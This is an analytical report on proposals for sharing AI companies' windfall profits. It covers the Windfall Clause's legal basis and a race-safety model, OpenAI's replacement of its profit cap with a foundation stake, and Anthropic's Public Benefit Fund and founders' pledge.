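Ana's pledge of half her company cost almost nothing in the week she made it. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly estimate what the clause would cost a company when it signs. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onward, and they discount future payments at 10 percent a year. The expected cost in 2019 is $649 million. By comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the most generous American corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in the same dollars.

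The calculation mistakenly multiplies a payment by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1, since a dollar invested at 10 percent becomes $1.10 a year later. The difference is small for one year but compounds over 41. The usual method gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, which is 2.6 times Gilead's giving instead of 1.6 times. A large technology company could still afford that, so the mistake only slightly weakens the argument.

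The assumptions matter far more. If the chance of the windfall is 10 percent and the payments would begin in five years, the expected cost of the same promise is about $333 billion.

### Why directors may lawfully sign

Directors of an ordinary American company owe a duty to the corporation and its shareholders, and shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. The case usually cited in defense of corporate gifts is *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953). A New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants had given $1,500 to Princeton University, and the state's highest court upheld the gift as good for the company in the long run. The suit was a friendly one, in which both sides wanted the court to settle the question.

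Courts now judge most such gifts under the *business judgment rule*. If directors are informed, act in good faith and have no personal stake in a decision, judges do not ask whether it was wise. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also requires gifts to be reasonable in size. Its courts use the limit on the federal tax deduction, 10 percent of a company's taxable income, as a loose guide. In *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), Delaware's highest court let Occidental Petroleum pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection, although the objectors valued the gift at 15 to 17 percent of net income. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, no American court has struck down a company's gift in any modern challenge.

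The payment in the $5 trillion example would be just under 10 percent, but at higher profits it would exceed that share. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to Mark Zuckerberg's stock options, which looked like reasonable pay in 2005 but would have looked absurd by 2013. The promise also brings an immediate benefit. The report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one, though differences between the firms or their workers may explain some of that gap.

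This argument is sound for Ana's board but not for Ben's, because it assumes that a windfall is improbable. Advances in AI that make a windfall more likely raise the expected cost of signing without raising the benefits as much. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this. They write that signing alone would not breach the directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent," and they call the project time-sensitive. They also draw the odd conclusion that a company's willingness to sign is mild evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. A public benefit corporation would have somewhat more room to sign, because its directors must also weigh a public purpose.

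A company that signs the clause early would struggle to get out of it later. In Delaware, shareholders normally have about three years to challenge a breach of duty, starting when the company signs. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year ship charter from 1986, and the court rejected the argument that each new payment was a fresh wrong. By the same reasoning, an investor who sued over a $488 billion payment in 2060 would be decades too late. A court would also hesitate to take a contractual right away from a charity that had done nothing wrong.

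Enforcement looks less certain elsewhere. New York and California still require some action in reliance on a charitable promise before enforcing it, though setting up the distributors would probably count. *England & Wales & Windfalls* compares English and Delaware law and concludes that several differences could make the clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom, where DeepMind has its headquarters.

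### Do the precedents fit?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause has more precedent than it seems to, and cite most of the cases this report has described. The table shows, for each promise, whether it came before the gain, whether anyone besides the promisor could enforce it, and what made it fall due.

| Precedent | Made in advance? | Enforceable by others? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
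| Union Minière's offer | No | No | None |
| Norway's oil fund | No promise to outsiders | No | None |
| Minneapolis's 5 percent givers | Renewed each year | No | Any profit |
| Google's 1 percent | Yes | No | None |
| Foundation-owned companies | Yes | Yes, through ownership | Any dividend |
| Giving Pledge | Partly | No | Death at the latest |
| Founders Pledge | Yes | Yes | Sale of the founder's shares |
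| Stadium clauses | Yes | Yes | Sale of the team |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Yes | Only by the nonprofit that ran the company | Returns above a set multiple |

Foundation-owned companies, the Founders Pledge and the stadium clauses pass the first two tests, but most of their triggers have little to do with the size of the gain. A foundation receives its share of any dividend, while the Founders Pledge and the stadium clauses require payment after a sale. The Seattle Mariners' lease comes closer than most to tying payment to the size of the gain, since the public gets nothing until the owners have earned 8 percent a year. OpenAI's cap, which the company has since replaced, is the only precedent from an AI company and the one most like the Windfall Clause.

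Lawyers can evidently draft such a contract, and some people have paid under broadly similar ones. None of these cases involves a company paying out a tenth of trillions of dollars in profit. Jeffrey Loria's sale of the Marlins comes closest to testing whether an owner will pay a contractual share of a large gain, and Loria initially said he owed nothing.

### Would the clause make AI development safer?

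O'Keefe and colleagues focused mainly on who gets the money. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether the clause would also make companies more careful. They added it to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's earlier model of a technology race.

In the model, several firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and a losing firm gets less, depending on its *enmity*, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5.

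Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second firm could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would earn it about 0.2. But it expects the same amount, half of 0.4, if it stays behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose any higher level of safety, the second firm would be tempted to cut corners and win. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap between the firms divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

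Now suppose the firms agree that the winner will donate part of the prize. Bova and colleagues assume that firms place some value on the good causes. Their *donation enmity* is the counterpart of ordinary enmity, so at 0.2 a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to a firm, whether it won or lost. Firms are less tempted to cut corners because losing is less bad when part of the winner's prize goes to causes the loser also values. Their formulas give these results for the race above.

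| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Second firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both firms gain by signing, even the one that ends up paying, because a smaller share of a safe prize is worth more than all of a prize that will probably be lost. Signing is also worthwhile in more cases when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors or they hate losing to each other more.

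The result is similar if the firms sign before they know who is ahead. In the paper's standard case of two firms, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 percent. Pledging the whole prize removes that risk, and firms still prefer to sign if their donation enmity is below about 0.4. Once the firms learn their positions, the leader may want a weaker clause but will usually prefer the original to none.

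I would not rely heavily on this elegant result for the clause as O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it. Their rates take about 10 percent of a $5 trillion profit, and the table shows that a 10 percent pledge has little effect in this race. Complete safety requires a pledge of two-thirds or more.

The firms also have to care about the good causes. If a firm doesn't care what its donations achieve, its donation enmity is 1, and in the formulas any pledge short of the whole prize reduces every payoff but has no effect on safety. A company run strictly for its shareholders may be close to this case, unless the donations earn it goodwill.

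The promise must also hold after a firm has won. Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because firms would rarely want to leave it during the race, when leaving would bring back the danger. Once a firm has won safely, the danger is over. In the example, the firm can then keep 1 instead of 0.87 by breaking its word, so its compliance depends on the contract and the courts. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and reply that firms have a strong incentive to find a way to commit themselves in advance.

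The model also assumes an *assurance contract*, in which nobody owes anything until all the competitors have signed. This removes the fear of being the only one to pay, but it gives each competitor a veto.

### Moving the profit out of reach

O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to look for loopholes and answer the obvious ones. If a signer moved its profit to a subsidiary, the contract could count the profits of the whole group. If it rushed to pay out the profit as dividends, it would break the law, because a company must allow for its debts before paying dividends. If it sold its AI system to a company that had not signed, the price would count as profit. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that. Selling it for $2 trillion would give the buyer a bargain, and the seller would still owe a share of that $2 trillion, so its shareholders would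 do better to keep the system.

These answers are sound, but they deal less well with a company that never reports the profit. An AI company can spend almost any sum on computers and salaries, and each dollar it spends this way sooner or later reduces the profit counted under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues mention unnecessary spending as a danger and hope that smoothly rising payments will weaken the temptation. They also consider basing the donation on the company's market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders, but then a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit. The contract also might not bind engineers who left to start a competitor.

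A company with a windfall would also be among the most powerful organizations on earth. It might out-argue the distributors in court, or bribe or threaten the people enforcing the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction, making the company pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They don't claim that these measures would solve the problem, which they think extends beyond the clause.

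### Investors who prefer a company that hasn't signed

If two companies need money to compete for the same windfall and only one has promised to give part of it away, an investor who expects the windfall will fund the other. The more public-spirited company may therefore lose to its competitor because of its promise.

O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the objection that the clause would deter investors, and they give two replies. The first is that windfalls are so unlikely that they make up very little of a company's present value, although they also cite evidence that weakens this reply: venture investors earn most of their returns from a few enormous successes. The second is that a company could pay in shares instead of cash and sell new investors a class of stock with a better claim on the windfall than the charities have.

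The second reply faces a dilemma. If the new shares still bear part of the cost, the investor has the same reason to go elsewhere, but if they are exempt, the company can dilute the promise by issuing more of them. For example, if a start-up signs when it has 10 million shares and then sells 90 million exempt ones, the clause applies to only a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that if the clause can't avoid creating perverse incentives, "it may not be a project worth pursuing."

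A rule that covered every competitor would solve this, which is one reason to prefer a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose taxing windfalls. In a shorter version of the proposal, they suggest that the contract could release a company once its combined taxes and donations passed some reasonable limit. But a country taxing an AI company would mostly spend the money on its own citizens, while the clause could send it anywhere. Persuading a few companies also looked easier in 2020 than persuading a legislature.

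### Nobody has signed

In May 2020, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, whether any would do so by 2025. The final forecast, from 121 people, was a 1 percent chance, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025. No major AI company is known to have signed since.

O'Keefe and colleagues gave companies several reasons to sign. A company would gain goodwill immediately and pay much later, if ever, and if it earned a windfall without sharing it, it might face heavy taxes or expropriation anyway. These reasons were strongest when a windfall looked most remote, but few people were then pressing companies to share one, so a company that declined to sign lost very little goodwill. By the time the public took the prospect of enormous AI profits seriously, signing had become expensive, so there may never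 have been a year when it was both cheap and worth a chief executive's attention.

Later proposals have mostly dropped the distant threshold. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax," under which the government would collect perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn each time someone uses their models. At that rate, a company with $10 billion of this revenue would owe $300 million, whether or not it had made a profit. The tax would also apply to every AI company in the country, which addresses the worry about investors.

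Other proposals would spread ownership of AI companies. The 2020 report discusses an early version by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a fund that would buy shares in these companies and give everyone dividends and a vote. Aguirre pointed out that companies would get used to such a fund because it takes effect immediately, whereas a company nearing the clause's threshold would have a strong reason to start resisting. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the shares would be very expensive and that directors would fight a large purchase. Neither difficulty arises when a company hands over the shares itself, and Anthropic chose shares when it set up its own fund in 2026.

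## OpenAI's profit cap and the foundation stake that replaced it

In 2019, a year before O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause, OpenAI promised to share all future gains above a threshold. In October 2025, before investors had received enough profit to trigger that promise, OpenAI replaced it with a block of shares.

### The 2019 terms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board.

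Each investor and employee agreed in advance to a *profit cap*, a limit on what they could receive. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff.

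OpenAI's profit cap was a stronger promise than most that companies and billionaires have made. The recipient, OpenAI's nonprofit, was a legal entity that also ran the company. Investors signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those directors could not vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI set no date for paying out profits, and it warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

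### A cap that rose every year

The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round of investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, but Fortune (2019) reported that this investment was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI expected those caps to be lower. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now."

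The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 200 times within four years and 1,500 times within fifteen. Investors who had not reached their cap by 2025 would never reach it unless their holdings grew by more than 20 percent a year, a rate few companies sustain for long. If the reports were right, OpenAI had weakened the cap well before removing it.

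The first investors may have been close to the original cap by then. Ignoring dilution, someone who bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would have had 100 times their money, on paper, when it reached $300 billion. By October 2025 it was worth $500 billion. Like Ana, OpenAI faced a much larger bill than it had when it made the promise.

### Ten months of bargaining

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would give up control, keep some shares, and run charitable programs in areas such as health care and education. News reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers, advocates and a former employee who opposed the plan, estimates that this stake was 9 to 19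 percent of the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, were already reviewing the plan. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it would still remove the profit caps. In September, board chair Bret Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

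The deal closed on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All own ordinary stock with uncapped returns.

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation receives. OpenAI calls the possible additional stake "significant" but has not published the number of shares. On this wording, the price has to be above the tenfold level at the end of the 15 years, so if it rose twentyfold by 2035 and fell back to nine times the starting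 price by 2040, the foundation would get nothing from the warrant.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on conditions, not to object to the deal, though neither formally approved it. The conditions are set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in an agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025).

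| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Directors | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| Purpose | The company has the same mission as the foundation |
| Safety and security | On these questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests |
| Releasing models | A committee of the foundation's board can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk limits would allow |
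| Separate boards | The committee's chair, and within a year one more director, serve only on the foundation's board |
| Staff and technology | The company gives the foundation reasonable access to both, free of charge |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its controlling shares, or a move out of the state |
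| Reporting | The company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year |

The California agreement is binding, and the state's attorney general can enforce it in a San Francisco court. Neither side can end it alone. Under Delaware law, that state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

The conditions are much stricter about control than about money. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis, to help analyze the deal, and California relied on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. But none of the published conditions guarantees the foundation a minimum percentage of the company. If OpenAI issues new shares equal to 10 percent of the existing ones, the foundation's 26 percent becomes 23.6 percent. California can use the 21 days to go to court but has no veto, and the foundation's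 board may decide to give up its controlling shares.

Critics also doubt that the foundation will use its control. When the deal closed, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Novo Nordisk has a milder version of this problem, where one man chairs both the foundation and the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts worried that the company could end up making the decisions and that OpenAI was misusing charitable tax exemptions.

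Not For Private Gain found that, under the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. That percentage falls as new shares dilute the foundation's stake. Even so, the group considers the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, mainly because of the safety conditions.

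The nonprofit also lost some of its promised control over AGI. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would govern any AGI technology, and Microsoft's license excluded that technology, so OpenAI might never have sold it. Under the new terms, the license no longer excludes AGI. The foundation keeps its say over safety and its power to appoint directors, but it has no separate right to decide what happens to AGI.

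### When the cap would have paid more

Let V be the company's eventual value and C the most that all the capped investors and employees together could receive. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets V − C if V is larger than C, and otherwise nothing. With a 26 percent stake it gets 0.26V. The cap pays more when

V − C > 0.26V, so 0.74V > C, so V > 1.35C.

OpenAI never published C. The table assumes that it is $1 trillion.

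| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

Once investors have reached their limits, the nonprofit receives all of every further dollar under the cap, compared with 26 cents under the stake. The cap is therefore like a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100 percent. OpenAI wrote it for a future in which one company builds AGI and becomes richer than any before it. In that future the cap is worth almost four times as much to the nonprofit as the stake, but it is worth nothing in the more ordinary futures at the top of the table.

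Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely OpenAI is to become extremely valuable. Suppose it ends up worth either $20 trillion or $500 billion. If the chance of $20 trillion is 1 percent, the cap is worth $190 billion to the nonprofit on average and the stake about $181 billion, so the exchange is roughly even. If the chance is 10 percent, the cap is worth $1.9 trillion and the stake $637 billion. People who take OpenAI's stated ambitions seriously therefore have the most reason to be unhappy with the exchange.

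This comparison leaves out several things, including the warrant, which would narrow the gap at the highest valuations. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI's share price would reach ten times its 2025 level at a valuation of about $5 trillion. The warrant's actual size is secret, but if it gave the foundation, for example, a tenth of all value above $5 trillion, it would add $1.5 trillion in the $20 trillion case. The foundation would then have a total of $6.7 trillion, compared with $19 trillion under the profit cap.

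C would also have grown with each new investor and with the reported 20 percent annual increase, which over 15 years would have multiplied an investor's cap by 15. The nonprofit reportedly also held about 2 percent of the old company, which makes the cap slightly better for the nonprofit than the formula suggests. An advantage of stock is that a charity can start selling it or borrowing against it decades before anyone knows how large V will be.

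Finally, the formula assumes that V is the same under both promises. If investors had refused to put more money into a capped company, OpenAI might have ended up worth much less, and the entire excess above the cap could have been worth less than a quarter of the uncapped company.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI relied heavily on that last argument. It said the new structure would help it raise money and keep talented people. Taylor (2025) added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Investors had pressed for the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. This was partly what O'Keefe and colleagues had feared. OpenAI raised billions of dollars under the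 cap, but when it needed tens of billions, investors wanted the cap removed.

Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter to employees, writing that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Competition is a good reason to expect a smaller windfall but a weaker reason to remove the cap. If competition keeps profits modest, investors will rarely reach the cap and will lose little by keeping it.

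The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit held most of the claim on the company's future profits and sold it far too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his estimate that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. He may be right, but the estimate depends on the chance of an enormous success and the size of the existing caps, which outsiders don't know. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have been immediately better off under the cap than with its stake if capped claims had totaled less than $370 billion. If they totaled more, it gave up only the chance of a later gain, though that chance could have been worth a great deal.

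Not For Private Gain argues more cautiously that the stake and warrant together are unlikely to match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, though it would welcome a match, and it asks OpenAI to publish the terms. It also raises the concern that a warrant tied to a tenfold rise will tempt the foundation to favor speed over caution when deciding whether to release a model. The warrant does create that temptation, but so do the ordinary shares, and a warrant that depends on the price after 15 years gives little reason to rush one release.

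The nonprofit agreed to the change, which is better than the promiser rewriting the promise alone. Its board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But Altman, who ran the business, was on that board, and the public, which the nonprofit exists to benefit, had only the two attorneys general to bargain for it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for humanity, and had then used it to build a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that it had made no such promise, that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control, and that he was trying to hold back a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

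In March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, refused to block the restructuring while the lawsuit continued. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the verdict. Musk said he would appeal.

He lost because he sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether the founders had made him an enforceable promise or broken it. OpenAI changed its structure in stages over several years, and the verdict shows that a donor who waits to see how far such a change will go may miss the deadline to challenge it.

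### What the foundation has received and paid

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, presumably under the warrant. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on a tax filing the newspaper obtained. The $167 billion total makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

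The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. It had owned the shares for only two months, so this is weak evidence of how generous it is. Nearly all of the money, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organizations in a single round of awards that December, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation later added $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026.

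When the restructuring closed, Taylor announced a larger commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," which means protecting society against the risks of AI. He gave no timetable. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of which would count toward the $25 billion. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份* (2026), a Chinese news brief.

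The foundation is therefore close to its first-year target if approved grants count, but not if only payments do. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years. The target is only 0.6 percent of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out 5 percent, or about $8 billion, a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. Spending $8 billion a year well would be hard for an organization that began hiring its main staff this year, and most of its wealth is in shares that don't yet trade on a stock exchange.

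### Giving Americans a share

In April 2026 OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed another way to share the gains from AI. A "Public Wealth Fund" would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no stocks. The paper was a suggestion to governments and did not commit OpenAI to contribute any particular amount.

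OpenAI may make a larger offer. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman and White House officials had been discussing a government stake in OpenAI for more than a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, which relays that report, says that OpenAI would donate between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to help start such a fund and that the two sides had not agreed on final terms. President Trump spoke of making the public "a partner" in AI companies. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would use a one-time tax, payable in stock, to give the government half of each leading AI company, with votes and seats on the board.

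No agreement is known to have followed. In October, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the AI companies had still not settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and after that a donation of stock would also need to satisfy many more shareholders.

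At the October 2025 valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI was worth $25 billion. If the company issued new shares to give the government that stake, every existing owner's stake would shrink. The OpenAI Foundation's would fall from 26 to 24.7 percent, a loss of about $6.5 billion, so part of the gift to Americans would come out of money already set aside for humanity as a whole.

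## Anthropic's share fund and its founders' pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and its founders have made three promises. The company has put shares into a fund for the public benefit, it matches shares that its employees donate, and its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. Anthropic has no charitable parent like the OpenAI Foundation.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). By December 4 the price was about 45 percent higher, or roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. All three promises are for stock, so their value changes with the share price.

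| | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' own donations (estimate) | 240 million | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Company's match | 550 million | $46 billion | $66 billion |
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $162 billion |

Together these come to about a sixth of the company. The founders' pledge is the largest amount and the easiest to withdraw.

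| Part of the commitment | Public Benefit Fund | Employee match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None for the first 5%; a 50% rise in value for each addition | An employee's donation | None |
| Amount | 5% of the company, plus 2% per addition if the board agrees | Three shares or one for each share donated | 80% of each founder's stock |
| Recipient | Not named | Charities the employee chooses | Not named |
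| Timing | Not announced | No deadline once the shares are in a donor-advised fund | Not decided |
| Who may change the terms | Anthropic | Anthropic, for future donations | Each founder |
| If the promiser does not pay | No named recipient who could sue | An employee may have a claim under the program's terms | Nothing |

### A fund that may grow

Anthropic announced the fund on October 18, 2026, a month before the company went public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5 percent of its shares that day if its stockholders approved. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reports, citing the filing for the share sale, that Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the total on June 30, including shares that employees and others had a right to receive. The company then issued about 1.4 billion new shares to the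 public and to its suppliers. If nothing else had changed since June, this would have reduced the fund's stake to about 4.6 percent.

The board may also add 2 percent of the shares to the stake for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which puts the first trigger at $124.50. On December 4 the shares were less than 4 percent below that. At $124.50, Anthropic would be worth about $2.3 trillion and the extra 2 percent about $46 billion.

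Each addition of shares is "at the board's discretion," according to Anthropic's announcement, so the price can reach the trigger without the fund receiving anything. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has a warrant that gives it a right to more shares if the price rises far enough.

The announcement also leaves the later triggers unclear. The second would come at $166 if each step adds half of the original $83, or at $186.75 if each trigger is 50 percent above the last. If the price rose tenfold, the first reading would allow 18 additions, or 36 percent of the company, and the second only five, or 10 percent. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the milestones in the coming months.

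The share sale provides some evidence on an old worry about the Windfall Clause, that investors would avoid a company that had promised part of its gains to others. Investors had known about Anthropic's fund for a month and still paid more than the $70 to $78 the company first suggested. But they were giving up 5 percent, a cost that was easier to calculate than what the profit cap would cost OpenAI's investors.

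### Who controls the spending

Anthropic is the only owner of the *limited liability company* (LLC) that holds the fund's shares. Anthropic's board therefore makes the final decision on what the fund gives away, unless Anthropic gives that power to someone else. A later board could also take the shares back, unless the fund's rules prevent it.

The company's unusual voting rules determine who sits on that board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the directors, four of the seven according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and the trustees choose their own successors. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder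 vote, enough to decide the other three seats.

On paper, people with no shares to protect choose most of the directors who control the fund. That is an advantage over Google.org, which Google's managers controlled. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust had also left one of its board seats empty in early October (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so each side had three directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

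Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors legal room to spend the fund generously, but the public can't force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over a failure to weigh the public purpose. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The board's decision on a $46 billion addition would be such a test.

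### Why Anthropic chose an LLC

Anthropic does some work for the public inside the company, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, because that work also has commercial value. The fund is for things that don't fit inside a business, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to "specific populations" (Anthropic's example is workers who lose out from AI). Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity so it could switch between forms of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which an LLC could otherwise fund.

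An LLC differs from a private foundation in three main ways:

- **Payout.** The 5 percent that a private foundation must pay out each year would come to $3.5 billion for a fund of $70 billion. An LLC has no minimum.
- **Disclosure.** A foundation files a yearly tax return that anyone can read, with a list of its grants. An LLC doesn't have to publish one. Anthropic's accounts as a listed company may show what the fund holds without showing who received its money.
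- **Tax.** A donor to a foundation can usually claim a deduction when making the gift. Anthropic can claim one only when the shares move on to a public charity, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips report.

The tax disadvantage probably cost Anthropic little. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Even if all of that had been taxable, the 10 percent limit on deductions for corporate gifts would have allowed Anthropic to deduct only $390 million, less than 1 percent of a $70 billion gift.

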